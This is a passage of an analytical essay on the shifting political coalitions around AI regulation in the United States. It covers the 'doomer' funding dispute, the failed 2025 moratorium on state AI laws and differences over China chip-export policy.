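Sacks was still describing the dispute as a fight with doomers when he attacked Open Philanthropy in 2025. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that a few wealthy donors linked to effective altruism have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans.

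The funding is real, and Justen puts Open Philanthropy's share at more than $530 million since 2016. But a gap between two very different countries is weak evidence about its cause, and Americans' fears don't match the ones the donors supposedly paid to spread. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among potential concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The foundation had no obvious reason to want that answer.

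Some funders on the pro-industry side came from opposing camps on the 2023 map. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. The Economist's 2023 article, which set leading laboratories against smaller firms, would have led a reader to expect the two to fund rival campaigns.

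The map fit Anthropic better. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that suited it, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) treats the exchange as part of a growing divide in Silicon Valley over regulation and safety. Andreessen had made much the same complaint about large AI companies in June 2023.

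Nobody could have used the map to predict the split on the American right. Transformer's article puts technologists such as Musk and Andreessen, and their ally Senator Ted Cruz, on one side and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson on the other. According to Justen, the populists distrust big technology companies and worry about jobs, child safety and religious values. The two groups had also fallen out over immigration.

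In July 2025, Sacks and his allies tried to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation. Bannon, Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Supporters tried again in November through a defence bill, and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters opposing the attempt. In December, Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

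Safety advocates welcomed their new allies. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing". He overstated their agreement, since people can oppose the same companies for different reasons, and someone who objects to a data centre may never have heard of the alignment problem. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists" who see the technology as another way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. They mostly protest and vote against data centres, though there has also been violence, including a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house.

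China policy divides people along another line. Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China, but the camps use this goal to argue for opposite policies. Safety advocates and traditional security hawks want strict limits on chip exports to deny China computing power. Sacks's side would rather sell the chips and make other countries depend on American technology.

Meyer's map of June 2023, with its three extremes, would have been a better guide to the moratorium vote than the two-camp maps that followed. It already included Whittaker's complaint about corporate power, some version of which Bannon and Warren share. But the vote was also about whether states or Washington should regulate AI, and doomers and accelerationists were not arguing about that in 2023. A senator could vote against the moratorium to protect his state's laws without having any opinion on whether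 AI might end the world.
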